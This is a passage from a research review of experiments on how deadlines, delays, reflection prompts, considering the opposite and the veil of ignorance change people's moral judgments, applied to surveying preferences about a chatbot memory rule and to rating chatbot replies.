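None of these differences was significant. Because money and staff were limited, the researchers had planned for only a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, so they could easily have missed a real one. A second analysis compared statistical models and favoured one without any effect of time by a factor of 3.6, which is modest evidence against an effect. Most of the variation in the answers came from stable differences between people, which suggests that the correlation of 0.2 assumed above for Frank and colleagues' laboratory study was not too high.

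If anything, hurried people in this experiment were more willing to sacrifice one person for three, which is the reverse of Greene's prediction.

### The average across moral dilemmas

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) statistically combines the published evidence on Greene's prediction in a meta-analysis of 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. Some studies used deadlines, delays or mental load. Others tired people out beforehand, or used instructions and exercises meant to encourage fast or slow thinking. Rehren scored a result as positive if slower thinking made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

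The pooled effect was g = 0.06 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12), where g measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). When Rehren analysed the methods separately, neither time limits and delays nor mental load had a significant effect. Studies that combined several methods should have been the strongest test, but they gave a small effect in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory predicts (g = −0.09). Some groups of studies fitted the theory better. The pooled effect was 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21) in studies that checked whether their method had worked and found that it had. It was 0.15 in studies of students and also in studies of Europeans, but Rehren knows of no version of the theory that predicts a stronger effect in either group.

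Published studies may also overstate the effect, because journals tend to prefer results that support a hypothesis. Rehren found fewer small published studies with negative results than would be expected by chance. One correction fills in the 17 studies that seem to be missing and brings the estimate to −0.02. Another estimates what a perfectly precise study would find and gives −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. Because this second method tends to overcorrect, Rehren suggests reading its result as a sign of no effect.

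The average effect was near zero, but the results varied far more than chance would produce. About 81% of the total variation came from differences between results within the same study. Some of the effects may be real but point in different directions.

The experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, one of the largest in the meta-analysis, is a good example. It tested time pressure on 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Across four dilemmas, people with a 35-second limit approved of the sacrifice 48.6% of the time, and people who had to wait 35 seconds approved 45.3% of the time. The difference was not significant, and it ran against Greene's prediction. But the dilemmas didn't all behave alike:

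| Dilemma | 35-second limit | 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley with a switch | 66% | 59% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Divert deadly fumes to another hospital room | 59% | 55% |
| Throw an injured person out of a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

The ten-point difference on the footbridge is as large as many of the driving effects. It is especially hard to reconcile with Greene's theory that pushing the man is the act people reject most strongly by intuition. On the lifeboat, hurried people were slightly less willing to make the sacrifice, as Greene would expect.

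In a separate experiment with 311 people, those under mental load approved of the sacrifice 46.0% of the time and the others 50.7%, a difference that was also not significant. The researchers also let participants choose between keeping a small sum of money and giving it to charity. Participants gave the money away 44.1% of the time when they had seven seconds to decide, and 46.3% of the time when they had to wait seven seconds first.

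One weakness of these null results is that the 35-second limit for the dilemmas may have been too generous. To check that time pressure worked, the researchers gave people a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, and hurried people gave that answer more often than those who had to wait (33.8% against 18.3%). But the puzzle had either a seven-second limit or a 20-second wait, so the check can't show that 35 seconds puts the same pressure on someone reading a dilemma.

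Rehren's meta-analysis also leaves out much of what developers ask people. It includes only judgments about what someone should do, or whether an act is wrong or permissible, and excludes questions such as "Would you push the button?" and "Which outcome would you prefer?" People who compare chatbot replies are usually stating a preference, and participants in the driving studies chose between outcomes. A survey question about whether a chatbot should be allowed to use old conversations does call for the kind of judgment the meta-analysis includes, but it has little in common with a trolley dilemma.

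### Why the driving studies stand out

Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π converts it to roughly the same scale as g. On that scale, the odds ratio of 0.44 in Study 1 is an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, more than seven times Rehren's average. The laboratory study's odds ratio of 0.71 is an effect of about 0.19.

The form of the question may explain some of the gap, but it is probably not the main reason. The time available may affect what people say they would choose more than what they judge to be right. But the later driving experiments also asked people to choose, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found a difference of only about four percentage points, while Dalla Bona and colleagues found no significant difference.

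The length of the deadline probably matters. Study 1 found a 15-point difference with a five-second limit, while Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey found a small difference with a 15-second limit. Tinghög and colleagues allowed 35 seconds. But these experiments differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, and Frank and colleagues found a gap only about half as large as Study 1's when they used a five-second limit in the laboratory. The short deadline and the exclusions in the online studies could together explain much of the discrepancy.

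The subject matter may explain much of the rest. In all the driving experiments, hurried people tended to spare pedestrians, whether this led to more deaths (Frank and colleagues' Studies 3 and 4), the same number (Studies 1 and 2) or fewer (Dalla Bona and colleagues, though the effect of time pressure was not significant there). Greene's theory can explain the first result but not the last. A simple habit of not hitting people on foot, which Americans learn when they are young, would explain all three. If hurried people fall back on that habit, their choices will look like a concern for duty when sparing pedestrians leads to more deaths, and like a concern for outcomes when it leads to fewer. The two effects would cancel out if scored by Greene's prediction.

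Time pressure can also affect moral behaviour outside trolley dilemmas. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or exploit them, then pay to punish the partner. Time pressure reduced moral punishment, and pauses for deliberation increased it. Time can therefore matter even when the average effect in trolley dilemmas is near zero, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on which response comes to people first.

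The effect of a delay on the memory rule is hard to predict. Most people learned as children how drivers should treat pedestrians, but they have no comparable habit for chatbots that remember conversations. Their first response might come from a recent news story about privacy, or from annoyance at having to explain a problem twice. The experiments on cars and trolleys don't show which of these responses would remain after a 15-second wait.

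### Time and the wording of a rule

Time also seems to affect how people apply a rule they accept. Suppose a rule says that a chatbot may use old conversations only if it has told the user. A company could follow the wording but defeat the purpose by putting the notice deep in its terms of service, where nobody reads it. Another chatbot might skip the notice for the engineer who built its memory and already knows how it works, which would break the wording without undermining the purpose.

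*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) examined everyday rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. In one case, Mary bans shoes in her house to keep it clean. A visitor might wear spotless shoes, which breaks only the wording, or walk in with filthy bare feet, which breaks only the purpose. In Study 4, 359 people read short cases of this kind and said whether the person had violated the rule. Half had to answer within four seconds, and the rest had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

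| What the person's conduct broke | "Violated", 4-second limit | "Violated", 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Wording only | 52% | 67% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

Time pressure and delay made almost no difference in easy cases, where the rule's wording and purpose supported the same verdict. When the two conflicted, participants who had to wait followed the wording more closely. Hurried participants also considered the wording but gave more weight to whether the conduct had done what the rule was meant to prevent.

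The exclusions are less of a concern here than in the driving studies. Flanagan and colleagues planned two analyses in advance, one including people who had missed the deadline and one excluding them, and both showed the same pattern. They also dropped 91 people, but for failing an attention check rather than for their response times.

A more serious problem is that the delay came with other changes. Everyone first read the case one sentence at a time, for five seconds per sentence. The delayed group then saw all the sentences again next to the question, and had to explain their answer in writing. They could check the exact wording of the rule, while the hurried group had to remember it. People may also find it easier to defend a verdict by quoting a rule than by guessing at its purpose. Either difference could have led the delayed group to favour the rule's wording, even without the extra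 time. An experiment that showed both groups the rule throughout, and asked neither for reasons, would test the effect of the delay alone.

A second experiment with 1,204 people found the same result, but it used the same kind of delay and so has the same problem. This time the researchers also varied how easily people could guess a rule's purpose from its text. When the purpose was obvious, hurried people rated breaking only the purpose as a clearer violation than breaking only the wording, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. People in the delayed group rated breaking only the wording as the clearer violation, by about 0.4 points. When the purpose was hard to guess, both groups gave more weight to the wording, especially the delayed group.

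These experiments concern rules for people, such as bans on dogs or phones, and no participant judged an AI system. But raters who check a chatbot's replies against written instructions do a similar task. If the effect carries over, two raters who agree on a rule could disagree about whether a reply breaks it because one of them had less time. The difference would be greatest in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

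## Prompts to reflect and to give reasons

Unlike an enforced delay, a reflection prompt tells people how to use their time. Survey designers can instruct people to think carefully, ask for reasons, invite people to review a first answer, or begin with puzzles meant to create a reflective mood. Rehren's meta-analysis groups instructions and puzzles together as "induction", but they make very different demands on people, and some of them seem to produce no extra reflection. None of the four kinds of prompt asks people to look for reasons against their own view, or responds to what they say as a chatbot could.

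### Which prompts make people think harder

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, ran the broadest comparison of such prompts. They randomly assigned 3,667 people in the UK to 18 conditions and gave everyone five reasoning puzzles. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but most people first think it costs 10. Solving such a puzzle usually means rejecting a first answer, so the researchers measured reflection by the number of correct answers. People in the two control groups solved an average of 2.24 puzzles.

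| Prompt | Wording on the screen or in the instructions | Median seconds per puzzle | Effect on correct answers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19 | |
| Think carefully, with a 20-second wait | "Carefully consider your answer" | 28 | 0.02 |
| Rely on reason | "answer each question by relying on reason, rather than emotion" | 21 | 0.01 |
| Give reasons in writing | "Explain your reasoning" | 78 | 0.19 |
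| Review a hurried first answer | "Carefully consider and either revise or confirm your answer" | 9, then 14 | −0.08 |

Telling people to think carefully didn't help them solve puzzles. A version of the prompt with a 10-second wait had little chance of working, because people without any prompt already spent 19 seconds on each puzzle. A version with a 20-second wait slowed people down, but they solved no more puzzles.

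Asking people to write down their reasons had a small effect here and a larger one (0.47) in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. It was also the only method that reduced plain mistakes, meaning wrong answers that weren't tempting. But it took four times as long. Of the 221 people who started this version, 12 didn't finish, compared with one of 203 in the group without a prompt. Like exclusions, dropouts can shift a group's average even if nobody changes their mind.

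The review prompt seems to have helped only by undoing the effect of a deadline. People had five seconds to give a first answer and then at least 10 seconds to reconsider it, and their average rose from about 1.6 correct answers to 2.1. But people who answered once, without a deadline, did slightly better than that. In the kidney studies, where participants were not rushed, they hardly ever changed a choice when given the chance.

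Isler and Yilmaz's experiment doesn't test puzzles as a prompt, because it used them only to measure reflection. The closest thing to such a prompt was a short training exercise in which people answered three trick questions, learned the right answers, and then read an instruction to reflect. This improved their scores by 0.31 standard deviations, and a longer version with explanations and a written summary improved them by 0.58. However, the exercise closely resembled the test, and it showed people that their first answers had been wrong, which puzzles without feedback don't do. Of the ten experiments in Rehren's meta-analysis that used puzzles as a prompt, only four checked whether the prompt had worked, and all four gave feedback.

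People's own reports of how much they reflected are a poor substitute for such a check. Participants told to rely on reason rated themselves much more reflective than the control groups did (by 0.93 standard deviations), but they solved no more puzzles. Asking people whether they thought carefully may therefore mostly show that they remember the instruction.

All of this evidence comes from puzzles with right answers, and Isler and Yilmaz caution that a method's effect probably depends on the task. A prompt to "think carefully" could fail to help someone solve the bat-and-ball problem but still lead them to consider shared family computers when deciding what a chatbot may remember. To find out whether a prompt changes views, researchers have to test it on questions of value.

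### A model of moral judgments in three numbers

The best evidence that thinking about reasons changes moral judgments comes from experiments that use the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model. The model is meant to solve a problem with trolley-style dilemmas. A person who refuses to kill one patient for organs that would save several others may be following a norm against killing, or she may just prefer to do nothing, whatever the situation. The standard dilemma can't separate the two because both lead her to refuse.

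Researchers who use the model therefore write four versions of each dilemma. In two, a norm forbids the action because it would cause harm, such as killing the patient. In the other two, a norm requires the action because it would prevent that harm, for example by stopping another surgeon from killing him. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

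Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, set out the equations. A person's answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, she chooses inaction with probability I. In the standard dilemma, where a norm forbids the action but the benefits exceed the costs, she can approve of acting either because of the consequences or because of a general preference for action:

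P(act) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

In one of their experiments, people who had only a light memory task had values of C = 0.21, N = 0.28 and I = 0.46. The equation then gives

0.21 + 0.79 × 0.72 × 0.54 ≈ 0.52

so they should approve of acting in about 52% of standard dilemmas. The next table shows what would happen if either N or I rose. Its last column gives the opposite version, in which a norm requires the action but the costs exceed the benefits. There the norm favours acting, so the formula is (1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I).

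| | C | N | I | Approve of the forbidden act | Approve of the required act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 52% | 53% |
| More sensitive to norms | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 47% | 57% |
| More reluctant to act | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 47% | 48% |

In the standard dilemma, both changes lower approval to 47%, so a researcher who used only that version couldn't tell them apart. In the opposite version, approval rises with one change and falls with the other. The increase in I comes from an experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, in which a heavy memory task raised I to 0.55 and left N almost unchanged (0.27). Earlier researchers had taken lower approval under mental load as a sign that counting lives requires slow thinking. By this analysis, load mainly made people more reluctant to act.

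### Three experiments on thinking about reasons

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used the model to study reflection. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes their methods for the news site PsyPost. Participants judged 48 dilemmas, and the researchers randomly assigned them either to think about reasons for their answers or to rely on their intuitions. They ran the experiment online with 165 people, in a laboratory with 249 students, and online again with 503 people.

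In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms. They objected more to actions that caused harm and gave more support to actions that prevented it. Sensitivity to consequences rose only among the students. The general preference for action or inaction shifted in opposite directions in the first two experiments and did not change in the third. Greene's theory instead predicts that reflection makes people attend more to consequences.

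The third experiment also included a group who thought about their intuitions before answering, but their sensitivity to norms didn't rise in the same way. Differences in response time didn't explain the results either. Ng and colleagues conclude that researchers should separate how much people think from what they think about. This distinction could help explain why delays have such inconsistent effects, since a delay changes only how much time people have.

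Ng and colleagues compared people who thought about reasons with people who relied on intuitions or thought about them, but had no comparison group that simply answered. Isler and Yilmaz found that an instruction to rely on reason did not change puzzle scores, while an instruction to rely on emotion lowered them by 0.53 standard deviations. If moral dilemmas work the same way, some of the difference that Ng and colleagues found may come from the instruction to be intuitive. Adding a request for reasons to an ordinary survey would then have a smaller effect than the experiments suggest.

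Ng and colleagues also didn't control which reasons people thought of. Participants may have recalled moral rules or thought of consequences that the dilemma didn't mention.

### Does the model measure norms?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, reject how the model divides moral judgment. They argue that reluctance to act is often a moral principle in its own right. A doctor who follows the rule "first, do no harm" will refuse to act in many dilemmas, and the model will record a preference for inaction even though she is following a norm.

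They also doubt that anyone can reverse a dilemma while keeping everything else equal. Most people think the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm that requires a surgeon to stop another surgeon from killing one. Intervening also has consequences of its own. The other surgeon may retaliate, or may know something the person intervening doesn't. An answer that the model attributes to a norm could therefore come from thinking about outcomes. Participants also may not share the researchers' view of which norm applies. In one dilemma, the researchers assumed that a norm requires paying a ransom to save a journalist from execution, but people can easily think of a norm against paying kidnappers.

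In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues agree that a preference for inaction can be a moral principle and that some of their labels were misleading. In their view, N describes how much people's answers depend on whether an action causes harm or prevents it, and doesn't show that anyone consciously thought about a norm. They also found that the ransom dilemma didn't work. In six of eight studies, people's answers didn't differ according to which norm was supposed to apply, and in the other two they differed in the wrong direction. But when they repeated the analysis without that dilemma, only one of 24 comparisons changed from statistically significant to non-significant or the reverse.

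Their other defence is that the model's predictions matched the data in 21 of 23 published studies. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the model has three adjustable numbers to match only four percentages, one for each version of a dilemma, which leaves one piece of information to test it. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, tested the model more strictly by letting people skip dilemmas they couldn't decide. This extra option let them estimate C and N separately for different versions. They report that a model with separate values describes people's answers better, which contradicts the assumption that one C and one N apply throughout.

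In the reasons experiments, people distinguished more sharply between causing harm and preventing it after thinking about reasons. The criticism does not overturn this basic result, but it leaves open whether people drew the sharper distinction out of duty.

### The puzzle prompt and its replications

An earlier and better-known experiment pointed the other way. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave people three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, either before or after three moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting a dying man to conserve oxygen. Consistent with Greene's theory, people who did the puzzles first rated such sacrifices as more acceptable, and within that group, those who solved more puzzles gave higher ratings.

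Pereira (2024) tried to replicate the result in a course at Stanford and collected the figures from earlier attempts in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*. Paxton and two colleagues had replicated the result in 2014 with a different dilemma and very few people. Attie and Knobe failed to replicate it in 2017, as did Fereday in 2019.

| Experiment | People analysed | Mean rating (1–7), puzzles first | Mean rating (1–7), dilemmas first | p |
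|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.05 |
| Paxton and colleagues, 2014 | 17 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.24 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | 0.72 |
| Pereira, 2024 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 0.26 |

Across the three failed replications, the average difference, weighted by sample size, was about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.52 in the original study. Pereira calculated that a study needs 86 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The original study had about half that many, so its result was probably a chance finding or a large overestimate.

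Pereira's own result also depends on which participants are included. Pereira excluded 81 of 241, mostly people who had solved no puzzles or failed an attention check. With everyone included, the group that did the puzzles first gave slightly higher ratings (2.83 against 2.68) instead of lower ones. The difference was not significant with or without the exclusions.

The failures may show that reflection doesn't lead people to favour outcomes, or only that puzzles don't make people reflect, a possibility Gouiran and Cova (2024) raise in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*. Familiar puzzles are especially unlikely to prompt reflection, and 63% of the people in Pereira's analysis said they were at least somewhat familiar with the questions, even though Pereira had replaced or rewritten the originals.

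A second experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene used arguments instead of puzzles. People read about consensual sex between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to deliberate. Time may matter more when people have a new argument to weigh.

People who tend to reflect give somewhat different answers from people who don't, a finding that has held up better than the effect of the puzzles. But Gouiran and Cova point out that the difference depends on the question. More reflective people are more likely to call a sacrifice permissible, but no more likely to call it the best or the required choice. In two studies with 455 and 428 people, they found that reflective people were also more tolerant of minor wrongdoing, which could explain the pattern without any special concern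 for outcomes. For a developer, asking whether a chatbot may use old conversations without notice is therefore different from asking whether it should, and reflection might affect the answers to only one of these questions.

### Order, framing and trained philosophers

A reflection prompt could also be useful without favouring either duties or outcomes, if it protected people from irrelevant features of a survey, such as the order of the questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical cases in different orders. Although philosophers think about moral cases for a living, the order changed their verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'.

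The order of the cases also substantially affected whether the philosophers later endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only a foreseen side effect. A survey about the memory rule might have the same problem. People who first read about a chatbot that remembers a user's diabetes could be more accepting of memory without notice than people who first read about a chatbot that reveals a secret on a shared computer.

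Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether a prompt to reflect would reduce the effects of order and framing on people's judgments. They used trolley cases and a scenario about a deadly disease, in which the same outcomes can be described as lives saved or as deaths. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". This did not reduce either effect, and philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. The study is hard to dismiss as too small or as a failure to slow people down, since Rehren lists 2,686 participants and records that those with the prompt took longer to respond.

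A person who has seen the cases in only one order can't know how another order would have affected her, so it isn't surprising that more thought fails to correct the error. A survey designer can deal with it directly by randomising the order and comparing the groups, which costs nothing and doesn't require anyone to reflect.

Asking people to write down their reasons may reduce framing effects more. Isler and Yilmaz cite several older experiments in which the wording of the disease scenario influenced people less if they had to justify their choices. In other experiments they cite, justification made no difference or helped only with some tasks.

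### When giving reasons makes choices worse

In some experiments, asking people for reasons made their judgments worse. In the best-known example, a 1991 paper, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who just gave ratings. Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when students chose college courses. They argued that people focus on reasons that are easy to think of and put into words, even when those reasons have little to do with what makes the jam good.

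Isler and Yilmaz list this paper among several in which justification was counterproductive, but they also list results, including their own, in which it helped. The results may conflict partly because the tasks differ. Solving the bat-and-ball puzzle takes steps that can be written down, and writing them down exposes the mistake. Much of what makes jam taste good is hard to describe, so a written list leaves it out.

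Judging chatbot replies has something in common with both tasks. A rater who has to explain why one answer to a maths question is better may catch an error. But if she has to explain a choice between two replies to a grieving user, she may pick the one she can describe as longer and giving more advice, although the other was kinder in a way she couldn't easily describe. Rules for AI have no equivalent of the expert tasters, so it is harder to say that giving reasons has made an answer worse, but the same distortion could still happen. "Privacy" is an easy reason to write down, while the comfort of not having to retell a painful story is harder to express. Isler and Yilmaz also warn that when a question touches on moral motives, asking people to justify their answers may lead them to give the answer that looks good. They found no sign of this in their own experiment, but it used problems such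 as working out the price of a ball, where a wrong answer doesn't make anyone look bad.

### What to expect on a rule for AI

None of the experiments described above included questions about an AI system, so any forecast for the memory rule is an extrapolation. A line such as "please think carefully" will probably change very little. Such lines didn't improve puzzle scores or remove order effects, and Rehren's pooled estimate for moral dilemmas, which covers delays and mental load as well as prompts, is close to zero.

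Asking people for written reasons is more likely to have an effect, though probably a small one. If the effect were 0.19 standard deviations, as in Isler and Yilmaz's puzzles, a developer would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is affordable for a survey on a few rules. Asking for reasons would be much harder to justify for the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model if raters took four times as long over each one.

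The direction of the effect is a guess. Ng and colleagues' results suggest that giving reasons would strengthen support for whatever norm people see in the question. For memory, the obvious norm is not to keep secret records of people, so support for notice might grow. But sensitivity to norms in these experiments also covers duties to prevent harm. Someone who thinks of the user with diabetes may conclude that the chatbot has a duty to remember, even without notice. More people are likely to think of that case if the survey begins with it.

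A developer could test whether writing reasons changes people's answers by comparing three groups: people who write their reasons before answering, people who first write about an unrelated subject for about as long, and people who just answer the question. The written reasons would also show which norms people had in mind, although Wu's experiment with swapped replies is a reason not to take them at face value.

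## Arguing the other side and judging from behind a veil of ignorance

People who write down reasons for their answer can leave out everything that counts against it. A technique called "considering the opposite" is meant to prevent this by telling them to look for reasons their first answer might be wrong. They may still favour a rule because it suits them. The veil of ignorance, a thought experiment from political philosophy, addresses this self-interest by asking people to choose a rule without knowing what position they will occupy once it applies. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tested the veil with rules for an AI assistant.

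### Imagining the opposite result

The standard procedure comes from Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*. They start from an idea they credit to Francis Bacon, that many biases arise because people don't think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 people, they compared prompting people to consider such possibilities with simply asking them to be fair.

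In the first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. People in this situation tend to find flaws in the study they disagree with and accept the other. Some participants read an instruction to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. Others had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result. That question reduced the bias more than the instruction to be unbiased did. The second experiment, in which people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality, had the same outcome.

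The appeal to fairness probably failed because it set a goal without giving a method. A supporter of the death penalty who thinks the opposing study is badly designed already feels fair, so she sees nothing to correct. Imagining the opposite result gives her something specific to do, and she may notice that she would have forgiven the same flaw in a study that supported her view. The appeal to fairness made the desired behaviour at least as obvious but worked less well, so participants were not simply trying to please the researchers.

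A later study tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have been given. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer worked outside the laboratory, giving experts someone else's figure for a value and then asking for their own estimate. Listing arguments against that figure reduced its influence on the experts' estimates.

### Correcting an estimate and revising a value

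An estimate has a right answer, so researchers can check whether considering the opposite made it more accurate. The death penalty experiment had no right answer to compare participants' views against, but researchers could check whether participants were consistent, because the same method deserves the same rating whatever it finds. A participant could be consistent and still hold her original view of the death penalty.

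Opinions on the memory rule involve both questions of fact and questions of value. A developer could eventually check whether users would stop trusting a chatbot that had hidden its memory, but no observation will settle how much secrecy matters if no user ever finds out. Considering the opposite can still expose an inconsistency. For example, someone who argues that users don't need a notice because they accepted the terms of service could ask herself whether she would accept the same argument from a company that sold the conversations.

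Most people seem to keep their first answer on questions of value. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (*Reasons probably won't change your mind*, 2018) had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then consider reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option or for both. People were slightly more likely to switch after seeing only opposing reasons than after seeing only supporting ones. But they were more likely to keep their decision than to change it whichever reasons they saw, and their first decision predicted their final one much better than the reasons did. They also rated reasons for their own side more favourably, the bias that Lord and colleagues designed their question to reduce.

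Even the switches that did occur may not reflect persuasion. In the retests of trolley-style dilemmas, some people switched without hearing any new reasons, and Rehren found that people's reasons could not easily explain such changes. Comparing the effects of supporting and opposing reasons controls for these changes, but supporting reasons may make people hold on to their first answer more firmly than usual, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of the opposing ones.

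Stanley and colleagues gave people ready-made reasons, whereas considering the opposite usually requires people to think of their own. People may find their own objections harder to dismiss, or they may pick weak ones and dismiss them at once. Longer exposure to arguments can have more effect. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) found that teaching did change people's views. Instruction lasts longer than a survey exercise and introduces arguments that students may never have heard. Few people have heard the arguments about chatbot memory either, so their first decision might influence their later views less than it would in a trolley dilemma.

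### A test on the memory rule

A developer could test this with an experiment on the loosest version of the memory rule. Participants would first rate, from 1 to 6, how acceptable it is for a chatbot to use old conversations without telling the user. The scale has no midpoint, so every participant has an opposing view to consider. The developer would then randomly assign each participant to one of four writing tasks of similar length and ask for a second rating.

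| Group | Task between the two ratings |
|---|---|
| Unrelated writing | Describe a recent journey |
| Appeal to fairness | Explain what a fair and unbiased person would think about before answering |
| Own reasons | Give two reasons for the first rating |
| Opposite | Give two reasons why the first rating might be wrong, and a case in which following it would turn out badly |

Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of arguing against oneself from the effect of simply writing reasons. The developer should record which of the three versions of the rule people prefer as well as their second rating, because someone may keep her verdict but add a condition. Asking about a few unfamiliar cases, such as a family that shares one computer, would show whether a change in people's judgment of the rule carries over to their judgments of cases. Repeating the questions a week later would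 show whether the change lasts. With 200 people per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between any two groups.

The average could mislead the developer because the exercise pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Suppose 70 of 100 people support the rule and the exercise converts one in ten on each side. Seven supporters switch to opposing the rule and three opponents switch to supporting it, so support falls to 66 even though the exercise was equally persuasive in both directions. Random wavering would leave support near 70. The developer should count the switches in each direction and compare these counts with those from the group that wrote about a journey.

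### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance as a fair way to choose principles for a society. People behind the veil don't know whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, so they can't tailor the principles to themselves. Rawls predicted that they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible, a strategy known as maximin. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the principles that gave the highest average welfare.

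*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate, randomly assigned fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Participants were promised a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest, and the assistant would add to the harvest. They could tell it to "collect as many trees as possible", which sent it to the dense fields, or to help the most disadvantaged players, which sent it to the sparse ones. The control group knew their fields before choosing, while people behind the veil found out afterwards.

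The researchers dropped 407 people who failed a comprehension test. Everyone took the test before the two groups received different information, so these exclusions are much less likely to distort the comparison than those in the driving studies.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst off (95% interval) | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that had become costly |
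|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 |
| 4 | People knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | Not significant |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant | Not significant |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the choice was more common behind the veil. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, which are far smaller than Study 1's. If half the control group had chosen to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of people behind the veil did so.

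*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a blog post by two of the researchers, describes a chart in which almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst off, compared with almost 25% of the control group. It also describes the control group's bar as about half as tall as the other, which would mean about 37%, so the control figure is uncertain. Each principle favoured half of the fields, so self-interest alone would predict about 50%, which is higher than either control figure. Unless the chart adjusts for people's positions, some people in the control group with sparse fields must have preferred the larger total.

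Gabriel and McKee also write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but in Study 5 the effect of the veil was not significant (p = 0.21). Participants in that study still saw bar charts of who would get what, without a sentence explaining each principle. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need principles stated in words to reason about them morally. But Study 5 had only 196 participants, so it could have missed a real effect.

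### Fairness or playing safe

People behind the veil might help the worst off because it seems fair, or because they fear landing in the worst field themselves. Weidinger and colleagues favour the first explanation. They asked participants why they had chosen their principle, and raters who didn't know which group a person was in counted mentions of fairness or equality. People behind the veil mentioned them more often in all five studies except Study 4. In Study 1, these mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for no more than 2.5%.

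Two problems weaken this comparison. People explained their choice after making it and seeing the harvest, and they might call helping the worst off "fair" whatever their reason for doing it. A general question about attitudes to risk is also a crude measure of how someone feels about losing a bonus in this game. One participant behind the veil wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone", which sounds as if they chose based on fairness once they couldn't tell which option would benefit them.

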